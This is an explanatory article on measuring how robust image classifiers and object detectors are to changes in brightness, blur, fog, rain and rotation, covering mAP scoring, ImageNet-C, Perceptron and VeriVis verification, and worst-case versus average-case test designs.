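# How robust image classifiers and object detectors are to changes in light, blur, weather and position

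## Classifiers, detectors, perturbations and how robustness is scored

Image classifiers and object detectors are programs, now almost always neural networks, that name what a picture contains. A classifier gives one label, or a ranked list of labels, to the whole image. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Both learn from large collections of labelled photographs, most of them sharp, well lit and upright. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving right answers when the picture is darker, blurred, foggy, tilted or shifted, but a person would still see the same things in it.

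Models are often less robust than their scores on clean pictures suggest. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) shows Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, missing objects that people can still find easily in a picture with added snow. Researchers often ask whether a more complex architecture makes a model more robust, and why detectors have sometimes been more robust than classifiers. The second question is hard to answer, partly because there is much less evidence on detectors. Of the studies reviewed in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021), 38 tested classification and only four tested detection. The question is also hard because classifiers and detectors are scored in quite different ways.

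### Marking a classifier

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, which has 1,000 entries for ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most classifier tests. The network scores every class and answers with the highest-scoring one. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which that answer matches the true label, and top-1 error is the remainder. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient, requiring only that the true label be among the five highest-scoring classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports a top-1 error of 23.9% on clean images for ResNet-50, a standard network, which makes its accuracy about 76%. Every image has equal weight in these measures, and a correct answer counts the same whether the top score leads by a small or large margin.

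### Marking a detector

Accuracy is a poor score for object detectors because there is no sensible way to count the times a detector correctly reported nothing. Any image has countless regions without an object, and nobody labels them. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) rejects accuracy for this reason. According to *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021), detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP).

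It starts from box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

If a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, set out the rest of the calculation. The scoring program pairs each true object with at most one predicted box, which must carry the right label and reach some threshold of overlap, commonly 0.5. A paired prediction is a true positive. All other predictions are false positives, including a second box on an object that already has one, and an object left without a box is a false negative. The program then pools the predictions for one class from all the images, sorts them by confidence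 and works down the list, computing at each step

precision = true positives ÷ all predictions so far

recall = true positives ÷ all true objects of the class

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes. The scoring program for COCO, the photograph collection behind most detector tests, also averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box that was 20 pixels out passes only the first four. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), the program assigns boxes to objects in order of confidence and takes the best precision at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall, which smooths the curve.

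AP depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence, as well as on the boxes themselves. Suppose a class has three true objects, and the detector outputs a correct box with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.6. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one third, two thirds up to a recall of two thirds, and zero after that, since the detector never finds the third object. AP is about 0.56. If the false box had a confidence of 0.5 instead, it would rank last and AP would be 0.67, even though the boxes would be the same.

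mAP depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. If fog halves all of a detector's confidences, its mAP stays the same as long as it still outputs the boxes, but a car that ignores every box below a confidence of 0.5 would lose many of them. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding rip currents at sea, reports both AP, which needs no cut-off, and F-scores, which combine precision and recall at one chosen cut-off.

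A detector can also fail in more ways than a classifier. Bolya and colleagues sort its errors into six types: a wrong label on a well-placed box, a badly placed box with the right label, both faults together, a duplicate box, a box on background, and a missed object. Only the wrong label has a close counterpart in a classifier. This is partly why a good mAP looks low next to a good accuracy. With the ten COCO thresholds, an mAP of around 50 out of 100 is considered good.

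### What the models have in common

Despite these differences, a classifier and a detector may share most of their network. The backbone turns pixels into features, arrays of numbers that represent edges, textures and parts of objects. A smaller part, the head, turns the features into an answer. Michaelis and colleagues tested most of their detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, which is also used as a classifier.

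Backbones come in two main types. A convolutional network, such as ResNet, slides small filters over local patches of the image, layer after layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other using attention. Gupta and Passerone (2025) explain in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* that this lets it capture relations between distant parts of the image. Among detectors, a two-stage model such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then labels and adjusts each one. A one-stage model such as YOLO or RetinaNet predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. DETR combines a ResNet backbone with a transformer that outputs the whole set of boxes directly.

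A "more complex" model can have a deeper backbone, more parameters, or extra components in the head, and there is no reason to expect each of these to affect robustness in the same way. Similarly, a classifier and a detector being compared may share a backbone and differ only in their heads, training sets and scoring rules.

### Four families of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to an image that doesn't change what a person would say the image shows. Researchers call it a corruption when a fixed image-processing program makes the change, and they usually apply it at five levels of strength, or severities. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 types of perturbation in the literature. They increased the strength of each until they could no longer understand the scene, then set the maximum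 at the level just below. Changes of light, blur, weather and position make up a large part of their list, which also includes noise, compression and colour shifts.

Changes of luminance, that is, of brightness or contrast, are the simplest. Let x be the value of a pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Multiplying every pixel by a constant darkens or lightens the picture:

x′ = a·x

with a below 1 for a darker image. A change of contrast moves every pixel towards or away from the mean m of the image:

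x′ = m + c·(x − m)

The benchmark ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, uses this second formula. In the adapted copy of its code in the software library YAMLE, c is 0.4 at severity 1 and 0.05 at severity 5. Severity 5 reduces a difference of 153 grey levels (out of 255) between two pixels to about eight. For brightness, the same code adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to each pixel's lightness and never subtracts. A good brightness score on ImageNet-C is therefore evidence that a model handles overexposed pictures, but not that it handles dark ones.

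Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′(p) = Σ k(q)·x(p − q), where the weights k(q) sum to 1

The kernel, or pattern of weights, determines the kind of blur. The weights in a Gaussian kernel fall off smoothly with distance. A disc gives equal weight to everything within a radius, which imitates a lens out of focus. A line imitates a camera that moves during the exposure. In YAMLE's copy, the disc has a radius of 3 pixels at severity 1 and 10 at severity 5. A radius fixed in pixels blurs a larger image less, which complicates comparisons between models with different input sizes. The blurred images can look alike, but Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that a detector that withstands Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from motion or poor focus.

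Weather needs more modelling. The standard formula for fog, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used to add fog to street scenes, blends the image with the colour A of the haze:

x′ = t·x + (1 − t)·A, with t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows and β is the thickness of the fog. At β = 0.02 per metre, the thickest setting in their dataset, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its own appearance and a car 100 metres away keeps 14%. Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, used a neural network to estimate them before applying the formula to pictures of building sites. ImageNet-C doesn't use distances. Its code mixes in a random cloud texture, which leaves the original image a weight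 of about 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Unlike in real fog, the weight is the same for near and far objects.

Rain and snow are overlays. In the simplest version the program draws streaks or flakes s and lays them over the image with some opacity α:

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·s

Duong and colleagues draw three such layers, for near, middle and far particles, with the nearest the largest and most opaque. Before adding the layers, they use an image-editing model to make the scene grey and wet or to put snow on the ground, because falling streaks alone do not make a scene look rainy.

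Spatial transformations leave the colours alone and move the content. A point at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, goes to

u′ = s·(u·cos θ − v·sin θ) + a

v′ = s·(u·sin θ + v·cos θ) + b

where θ is the angle of rotation, s the change of scale, and a and b the shift. Such changes can easily go too far. Lambertenghi and colleagues dropped rotations, shears and reflections from their driving tests, since a road turned upside down would defeat a human driver as well.

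When testing a detector, fog or blur leaves the true boxes in place, but a spatial transformation requires the tester to move them with the picture. Becker and colleagues point out that a common stretching corruption, the elastic transform, comes without this correction, so part of the measured loss comes from misplaced boxes. Even a corrected box may be wrong. Suppose a ball fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels and the tester rotates the picture by 15 degrees. The smallest upright rectangle around the rotated box's corners has 1.5 times the area of the old box, but the ball still needs only 100 by 100 pixels. A detector that boxes the ball perfectly now gets an IoU of 0.67 and fails six of the ten COCO thresholds. Classifiers do not have this problem, because the label "ball" is still correct after the rotation.

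These changes do not depend on the model under test, unlike adversarial perturbations, which an optimiser tailors to a model to cause an error and which are often too small to see. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe adversarial tests as measuring worst-case performance under changes limited to a small size, and corruption tests as measuring average-case performance.

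### Three designs for a test

In one test design, the tester finds the minimal perturbation for an image by increasing the strength of a single change, such as the angle of rotation, until the model fails. Zhong, Hu and Chen (2020) did this in *Quantifying DNN Model Robustness to the Real-World Threats* for 13 ImageNet classifiers, three detectors and three commercial services that screen images for unwanted content, without assuming an attacker. The result is a number for every image in meaningful units, such as degrees or pixels. The tester also needs a failure criterion, a rule for when an output counts as an error. This is fairly easy to set for a classifier, but for a detector the tester must decide whether losing one box out of ten is a failure, and that choice can determine which model looks more robust.

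A second design fixes the strengths in advance and computes the usual score at each. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the same test images, and Michaelis and colleagues applied the same scheme to detectors. If a classifier that fails on an image also fails at every greater strength, its top-1 accuracy at a given strength is the share of images whose minimal perturbation is larger than that strength. A detector's mAP can't be derived this way because it pools boxes from the whole test set, so a detector can do well by one design and badly by the other.

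The same severity level, from 1 to 5, can mean different amounts of damage for different corruptions. Becker and colleagues measured how much each corruption changes COCO photographs. By peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel and is higher for closer matches, the weakest fog (severity 1) does more damage than the strongest Gaussian blur (severity 5), scoring 13.9 decibels against 20.8. By LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, the blur does more damage, scoring 0.54 against 0.21 for the fog. For the elastic transform, severity 5 is milder than severity 1 on both measures. An average over corruptions and severities is still useful for comparing models on identical images, but it is poor evidence that fog is harder for models than blur, or the reverse.

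The remaining design uses real photographs taken under different conditions, so the results don't depend on how well weather is simulated. Michaelis and colleagues, for example, trained a detector on driving scenes in clear weather and tested it on scenes in rain and snow, and did the same for day and night. But the rainy pictures show different streets and traffic from the clear ones, which may partly explain a lower score. Duong and colleagues avoid this problem by making 11 altered versions of each of 3,109 building-site scenes, but their weather is synthetic. Studies with real photographs often report effective robustness, which is how far a model's score on the new pictures exceeds the score expected from its results on clean ones.

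### Absolute drop and retained performance

Once a model has a clean score and a perturbed score, there are two obvious ways to put them together:

absolute drop = clean score − perturbed score

retained performance = perturbed score ÷ clean score

Absolute drop and the percentage of the score retained can rank models differently. In an invented example, a classifier's accuracy falls from 76 to 60 and a detector's mAP falls from 40 to 28. The detector loses 12 points and the classifier 16, so the detector is more robust by absolute drop. But the classifier retains 79% of its score, compared with 70% for the detector. A low starting score is enough to cause this disagreement, since a model that starts at 40 has fewer points to lose. Neither measure makes a point of mAP equivalent to a point of accuracy. The detector may have lost its 12 points because its boxes shifted by a few pixels, an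 error that classification accuracy doesn't measure.

The disagreement also arises among detectors scored on the same images with the same rule. The last three rows below come from Michaelis and colleagues, who averaged COCO mAP over all 15 corruptions and five severities.

| Model | Clean score | Perturbed score | Absolute drop | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 76 | 60 | 16 | 79% |
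| Invented detector | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 backbone | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, larger ResNeXt-101 backbone | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 backbone | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |

The three real detectors lose almost the same number of points, but the share of performance they retain rises from a half to nearly two thirds as the models get stronger. The stronger models are therefore clearly more robust by retained performance, but not by absolute drop. Michaelis and colleagues favour the retained-performance measure and credit the backbones for the improvement.

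## Tests that search for the smallest change causing an error

These tests find the smallest change to each image that causes an error. One photograph of a dog may have to lose 90% of its brightness before a classifier mislabels it, while another may have to lose only 20%. Zhong, Hu and Chen proposed a standard framework for such searches and applied it to both classifiers and detectors. The framework starts with safety properties that correspond to common failures. One such property is that an image's label should stay the same when the image is dimmed. For each property, a metric measures the smallest perturbation that violates it, and several criteria then capture different aspects of robustness. The paper's abstract gives no scores or rankings, so the abstract alone is not evidence that either detectors or classifiers are more robust.

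The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, an open-source tool from the technology company Baidu, tests classifiers, detectors and cloud services through one interface. Readers can study its code to see how such a search works. Its documentation does not link any of its settings to the results of Zhong, Hu and Chen, who may have used different settings.

### Raising the strength step by step

A test in Perceptron needs a model, an image, a kind of change and a rule for what counts as a failure. The program increases the strength of the change in steps, stops at the first failure and records how far the changed image is from the original.

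For brightness, Baidu's published code (2019) multiplies every pixel by a factor and cuts off values above the maximum. By default it takes 500 steps towards a nearly black image and 500 towards a white one. The darkening factors fall by about 0.002 at a time (0.998, 0.996 and so on), but the brightening factors rise by about 0.5, so the first attempt makes the picture 51% brighter. A classifier that fails as soon as a picture is 10% brighter therefore gets the same result as one that fails only at 50%.

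The worked examples for the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark include a warning that testing in ordinary steps can make the safe range look wider than it is. A slower verification mode changes the brightness factor by about 0.000015 at a time. At that step size, darkening one image all the way takes about 65,000 runs of the model, and brightening it all the way would take 16.5 million.

The other tests follow the same pattern. The defaults in the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Safety Metrics* are 1,000 steps for contrast and rotation and 10,000 for Gaussian and motion blur, with shifts of up to five pixels in each direction. For contrast, the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark code blends the image with mid-grey:

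x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·0.5

ImageNet-C instead blends each image towards its own mean, which keeps the overall brightness the same. Perceptron's version brightens dark images as well as lowering their contrast. At ε = 0.5, for example, the mean of a dark photograph rises from 0.2 to 0.35.

### Mean squared error as a measure of size

Perceptron's default distance is the mean squared error (MSE). Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.distances* (2019) defines it as the average squared difference between old and new pixel values, divided by the square of the pixel range. The divisor is 1 when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

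Dimming by a factor k turns a pixel x into kx, a change of (1 − k)x, so

MSE = (1 − k)²·mean(x²)

Halving the brightness of a daylight photograph with a mean squared pixel value of 0.25 gives an MSE of 0.0625, while halving the brightness of a dusk photograph with a mean square of 0.04 gives an MSE of 0.01. If a classifier fails at half brightness on both, it appears about six times as robust on the daylight photograph when measured by MSE. This doesn't affect the ranking of two classifiers on the same image, because the one that withstands more dimming always gets the larger MSE. But in an average over many images, bright pictures count for more than dark ones.

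MSE is no use for comparing a dimming with a rotation. Dimming changes each pixel in place, whereas a rotation or shift replaces each pixel with one from elsewhere in the picture, so the squared difference depends on how much neighbouring parts of the picture differ. If a picture consists of black and white vertical stripes, each four pixels wide, a sideways shift of four pixels swaps black and white throughout. This gives an MSE of 1, the largest possible, though a person would hardly notice the change. Dimming the same picture to complete blackness changes only the white half of the pixels and gives an MSE of 0.5, half the value for the shift.

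Rotations have the same problem. Rotating a 224-pixel-wide picture by two degrees moves the pixels in the middle of each side by about four pixels. That produces a large MSE if the picture shows a picket fence and almost none if it shows a clear sky. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out more generally in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a small rotation usually looks slight to a person but can be a large change measured pixel by pixel. Consistent with this, the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Leaderboard* uses MSE for salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots) but gives its rotation results as a range of angles.

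### Deciding when a detector has failed

Under the basic rule for classifiers in the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Summary*, a model fails when its top label is no longer the original one. Under a more lenient rule, it fails only when the original label drops out of the top k, and some of the worked examples set k to 10. In several of those examples, the "original" label is the model's own answer on the clean image, so the test measures whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct, and a classifier that calls a cat a dog at every level of brightness would pass. Google's SafeSearch, which screens images, fails when the probability it assigns to a picture being unsafe drops below a threshold. This rule counts unsafe pictures that the service lets through, but not harmless ones that it blocks.

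Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.criteria.detection* (2019) defines several rules for deciding when a detector has failed. The simplest, TargetClassMiss, counts a failure only when a chosen class no longer appears anywhere in the output. If the class is "car" and the picture shows ten cars, the detector can miss nine of them and still pass. It can also pass after missing all ten if it wrongly labels another object as a car. A regional version requires a box of the right class to overlap a chosen part of the picture, but any overlap is enough, so a box that has shifted almost entirely off the car still passes.

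WeightedAP is more elaborate. Despite its name, it does not compute average precision and takes no account of how the detector ranks its boxes. The program pairs predicted boxes with true ones wherever their IoU is at least 0.5, whatever their labels, and with the default settings computes

score = (L + F + M + 0.1·U) ÷ 3.1

L is the share of paired boxes with the wrong label. F and M are penalties of at most 0.1 each for false boxes and missed objects. U is the number of false boxes and missed objects divided by the total number of pairs, false boxes and missed objects. The detector fails when the score passes a threshold the tester chooses.

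The table applies both rules to invented cases in which the cars are the same size and fill a fairly large part of the picture.

| Detector's output | TargetClassMiss for "car" | WeightedAP score |
|---|---|---|
| One car, well boxed but labelled "truck" | Fail | 0.323 |
| One car, no box | Fail | 0.065 |
| Ten cars, one labelled "truck" | Pass | 0.032 |
| Ten cars, one without a box | Pass | 0.006 |
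| Ten cars, no boxes at all | Fail | 0.035 |

WeightedAP penalises mislabelling one car out of ten about as heavily as missing all ten. If the tester sets the threshold at 0.1, a detector that outputs nothing never fails. This would be a serious flaw in a test of fog or darkness, where detectors are likely to miss objects.

Because these rules differ so much, the same detector could have a breaking point at mild dimming under one rule and at near-blackness under another. Perceptron's worked example applies TargetClassMiss to YOLOv3 and a picture of a car. When a picture contains several objects of the class, this rule is also much easier to satisfy than the top-label rule, which may favour detectors over classifiers.

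### Checking every value in a range

A stepwise search can miss failures that lie between its steps. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a tool that avoids this problem. Pixel positions and values in a digital image are whole numbers, so even a continuous change can produce only a finite number of different images. VeriVis generates all of them and checks whether the model gives the same answer on each. If it does, the model is provably stable on the original image over the whole range of the change.

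Pei and colleagues tested brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, between −100 and 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which gives only 200 altered images to check. Rotation takes more work. Each pixel moves along a circle as the image turns, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line midway between two rows or columns, so only the angles at which some pixel's rounded position changes need checking. Between −2 and 2 degrees there are at most 95,496 of these angles for an image 224 pixels square, and checking them all took about 12 minutes per image for VGG-19, a classifier with 19 layers, on a laptop with a graphics card. The guarantee depends on rounding pixel positions, because software that blends neighbouring pixels as it rotates an image, as Engstrom and colleagues' does, can produce images that VeriVis never checks.

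Pei and colleagues applied 12 transformations to 15 systems: six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer cars. None was the kind of detector scored by mAP. A classifier failed when its top label for an altered image differed from its top label for the clean image. The table gives the average number of failures per image as a share of the largest possible number of altered images. Box blur replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it, here 2 to 10 pixels wide.

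| Classifier | Top-1 error, clean | Box blur | Brightness, ±100 | Rotation, ±2° | Shift, ±10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 29.5% | 56% | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| VGG-19 | 27.3% | 28% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| MobileNet | 29.3% | 41% | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.2% | 67% | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Inception-v3 | 21.8% | 44% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Xception | 21.0% | 19% | 11% | 5% | 49% |

No classifier is the most robust overall. Xception has the fewest failures under blur, brightness and rotation but by far the most under shifts. ResNet-50 has the most failures under blur and the fewest under shifts. VGG-19, which is VGG-16 with three more layers, does better than VGG-16 under blur and worse under rotation. Each figure is an average over only ten images, so a few unusual images could account for many of these differences. Inception-v3 and Xception also take images 299 pixels wide,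 while the others take images 224 pixels wide, so a blur or shift of a given number of pixels is a smaller change for those two.

The commercial services were no more stable. Out of 200 brightness settings, an average of 25 changed the top answer of Clarifai's service and about 100 changed that of Microsoft's. Each service uses its own set of labels, and some of these changes may be between labels that mean nearly the same thing. Pei and colleagues also tested looser rules, which let the answer on the altered picture match the model's second, third or later choice on the clean picture. Accepting the second choice significantly reduced the number of failures, and accepting later choices made less difference, so many of the failures were swaps between the model's top two answers.

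Their largest experiment tested MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet test images. MobileNet kept the same answer throughout on 28.5% of them under median smoothing (a form of blur), 34.6% under erosion (which spreads dark areas), 31% under dilation (which spreads bright areas) and 32.8% under reflection. The average, 31.7%, is less than half of MobileNet's ordinary accuracy of 70.7%. However, the reflections included turning the picture upside down, which is not a small change.

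VeriVis also produced evidence against the common assumption that a model which fails at one strength will fail at every greater one. The assumption roughly held for box blur on MobileNet, where squares wider than about six pixels nearly always caused an error on the example image. For brightness, the failing values followed no obvious pattern. A model may fail when a picture is slightly darker, succeed when it is darker still and then fail again. A search that stops at the first failure still finds a real error, but the model may work at some greater strengths. A search with coarse steps, such as Perceptron's default steps for brightening, can also skip a range of failing values.

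Real pictures are often both dark and blurred. Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet on combinations of box blur, brightness changes and shifts, and found more failures than multiplying the numbers for the separate changes would predict. A model that passes each test alone may therefore still fail when the changes are combined.

### The worst case and the average case

Engstrom and colleagues tested larger movements, combining rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 combinations per image. For their worst-case score, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination. They also measured accuracy with one random combination per image, and with the worst of ten random combinations.

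| Test images | Clean | One random combination | Worst of ten | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 94% | 73% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 93% | 61% | 20% | 3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76% | 63% | 48% | 31% |

Rotation caused more errors than shifting. On ImageNet, the worst rotation alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 45%, and the worst shift alone reduced it to 60%. The loss of a picture's corners when it is rotated does not explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to the images so that nothing fell outside the frame, and trained a ResNet-50 on such images. Its accuracy still fell from 74% to 15% in the worst case.

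The angles that cause errors are scattered here too. A classifier may be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 15. This makes failures hard to find with gradient methods, which repeatedly change the image's angle and position in whichever direction increases the model's error. Such a search reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only to 63%, no lower than a single random try. Similarly, Pei and colleagues' VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a gradient method. For changes with only two or three adjustable numbers, enumerating the possible values is slower but much more reliable.

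A worst-case score can be far below an average one, as the 31% and 63% on ImageNet show. It also depends on how many combinations the tester tries, since adding more can lower it but never raise it. In an invented example, two classifiers are each tested on 775 versions of every image. The first gets exactly one version of each image wrong, so it scores 0% in the worst case and 99.9% on average. The second gets every version right for 70% of the images and every version wrong for the rest, so it scores 70% on both measures.

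A worst-case search can prove that a range of changes contains a failure or, if it checks every possible image in that range, that it contains none. This is useful when a single error could do serious harm. The search cannot measure how often the model will fail in ordinary use, because that also depends on how common each angle or level of light is. The 63% does not estimate this rate either, because it comes from combinations spread over the whole range, and people seldom hold a camera 30 degrees off level. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) makes the related argument that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of robustness to natural changes. The corruption tests of Hendrycks and Dietterich avoid this problem by measuring average performance at set strengths, but they can miss rare failures.

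Training can raise average accuracy without raising worst-case accuracy much. Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to ResNet-50's training images. Its accuracy with one random combination rose from 63% to 69%, but its worst-case accuracy rose by less than two points, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 66%. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised worst-case accuracy to 53%, with no loss on clean images. Letting the classifier vote over several slightly altered copies of each test image raised it to 56%. All these models had the same architecture, so a large difference in robustness between two models need not come from their design.

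### Why some images are fragile

The ImageNet figures also suggest that failures are concentrated in certain images. If every image had the same 63% chance of being classified correctly under each random combination, only about 1% would be classified correctly under all ten, but 48% were.

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, studied which images these are. (Their first author, Ziyuan Zhong, is not the Zhenyu Zhong of the framework described earlier.) They gave each image a score called neighbour accuracy:

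neighbour accuracy = correct answers ÷ (1 + number of altered copies)

The 1 stands for the original image, which also counts. The copies were randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels, about 10% of the image width. The classifiers were three convolutional networks (a ResNet, a VGG and a Wide ResNet), each trained separately on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on greyscale pictures of clothing.

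On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test images had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, and 20% were below 0.5. The ResNet correctly labelled every rotated copy of one bird picture but only about half the altered copies of another, misclassifying the rest as aeroplanes, cats or dogs.

The same images tended to be fragile across networks. Between any two of the three networks, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of clothing images and 81% of house numbers. Much of the fragility therefore seems to come from the images or the shared training data, and less from the architecture. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because many images have a neighbour accuracy of 100%, and networks will agree on such easy images whatever their design. The three networks also have similar designs, and none was a vision transformer or a detector.

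To see what fragile images have in common, Zhong, Tian and Ray examined the features that each network computes just before it chooses a label. They found the centre of each class in this space and computed, for every image,

r = distance to the centre of its own class ÷ distance to the nearest other centre

A value of r near 1 means that the image lies about midway between two classes. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, r averaged 0.96 for images with a neighbour accuracy below 0.5 and 0.58 for the others. This suggests that images with low neighbour accuracy start near a class boundary, so a rotation can move them across it even if it shifts them only slightly in the feature space. An unusual picture of a bird that already looks somewhat like an aeroplane would be an example.

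The network's confidence is a poor guide to which images are fragile, because the network labels many fragile images correctly and with high confidence when they are upright. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, a test based on low confidence correctly flagged 1,218 fragile images, with 206 false alarms. A small network trained on the features correctly flagged 3,844, with 764 false alarms.

A method that needs no access to the features does even better. It makes 15 altered copies of a picture and flags the picture if the classifier's answers vary too much. At the 0.75 cut-off, its F-score averaged 96.5%. The copies come from the same rotations and shifts that define fragility, so the method comes close to measuring neighbour accuracy directly, which helps explain the high score.

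Zhong, Tian and Ray also found fragile images when they added rain and fog to pictures from a driving simulator. They tested three networks that predict a steering angle, counting an answer as correct if it stayed within a set tolerance. Of the pictures that the networks handled correctly in clear conditions, 45.8% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75. The feature-based method identified these pictures with an F-score of at most 78.9%, compared with 91.4% at best for rotated pictures.

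## Classifiers on synthetic corruptions of fixed severity

Testing every classifier on the same saved images, altered at a few fixed strengths, takes much less computation than searching for the smallest harmful change to each image. The standard set of such images is ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich.

### The corruptions in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which classifiers are not trained on. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups.

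| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise (scattered coloured dots) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom (the camera moving quickly towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice on the lens or window), fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform (small regions stretched or squeezed), pixelation, JPEG compression |

With five severities each, the corruptions produce 3.75 million pictures. Of the two luminance changes, brightness counts as weather because it varies with daylight, and contrast counts as digital. An average over the "weather" group therefore includes a change that has little to do with rain or fog. The only spatial transformation is the elastic transform, and no picture is rotated or shifted as a whole.

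Where possible, the program varies a corruption from image to image, so each picture gets a different pattern of fog, for example. It saves the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds a little compression damage to every corruption. Some researchers corrupt the images in memory instead, which can change the scores, so small differences between papers may not reflect differences in robustness.

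Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions and to say so if they do. They allow ordinary cropping and mirroring, as well as other distortions. They also provide four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

### Mean and relative corruption error

Some of the corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, mislabels 56.5% of images under the brightness change and 92.3% under impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. To put corruptions on a more equal footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the top-1 error under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

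CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) ÷ Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

The mCE includes errors that the classifier would have made on the clean image anyway. A second measure, relative corruption error, counts only the additional ones:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] ÷ Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

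Take ResNet-50 in fog. AlexNet's error is 43.5% on clean images and 81.9% in fog. The published table gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 66% for fog, so its own error rate there is 0.66 × 81.9 = 54.1%. Its clean error is 23.9%. The relative corruption error is therefore

(54.1 − 23.9) ÷ (81.9 − 43.5) = 30.2 ÷ 38.4 = 79%

which matches the published value. ResNet-50 loses about a fifth less accuracy in fog than AlexNet does.

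The relative score divides by the error that each corruption adds to AlexNet. Brightness adds 13 points and impulse noise adds 49, so one extra point of error under brightness raises a network's relative score almost four times as much as one under impulse noise. A corruption that AlexNet handles well can therefore dominate a comparison. For example, SqueezeNet, a small network with almost the same clean error as AlexNet, has a relative error of 229% for JPEG compression.

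### From AlexNet to ResNet, and after

The best-known result from 2019 is that networks had become much more accurate without becoming much more robust.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
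| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
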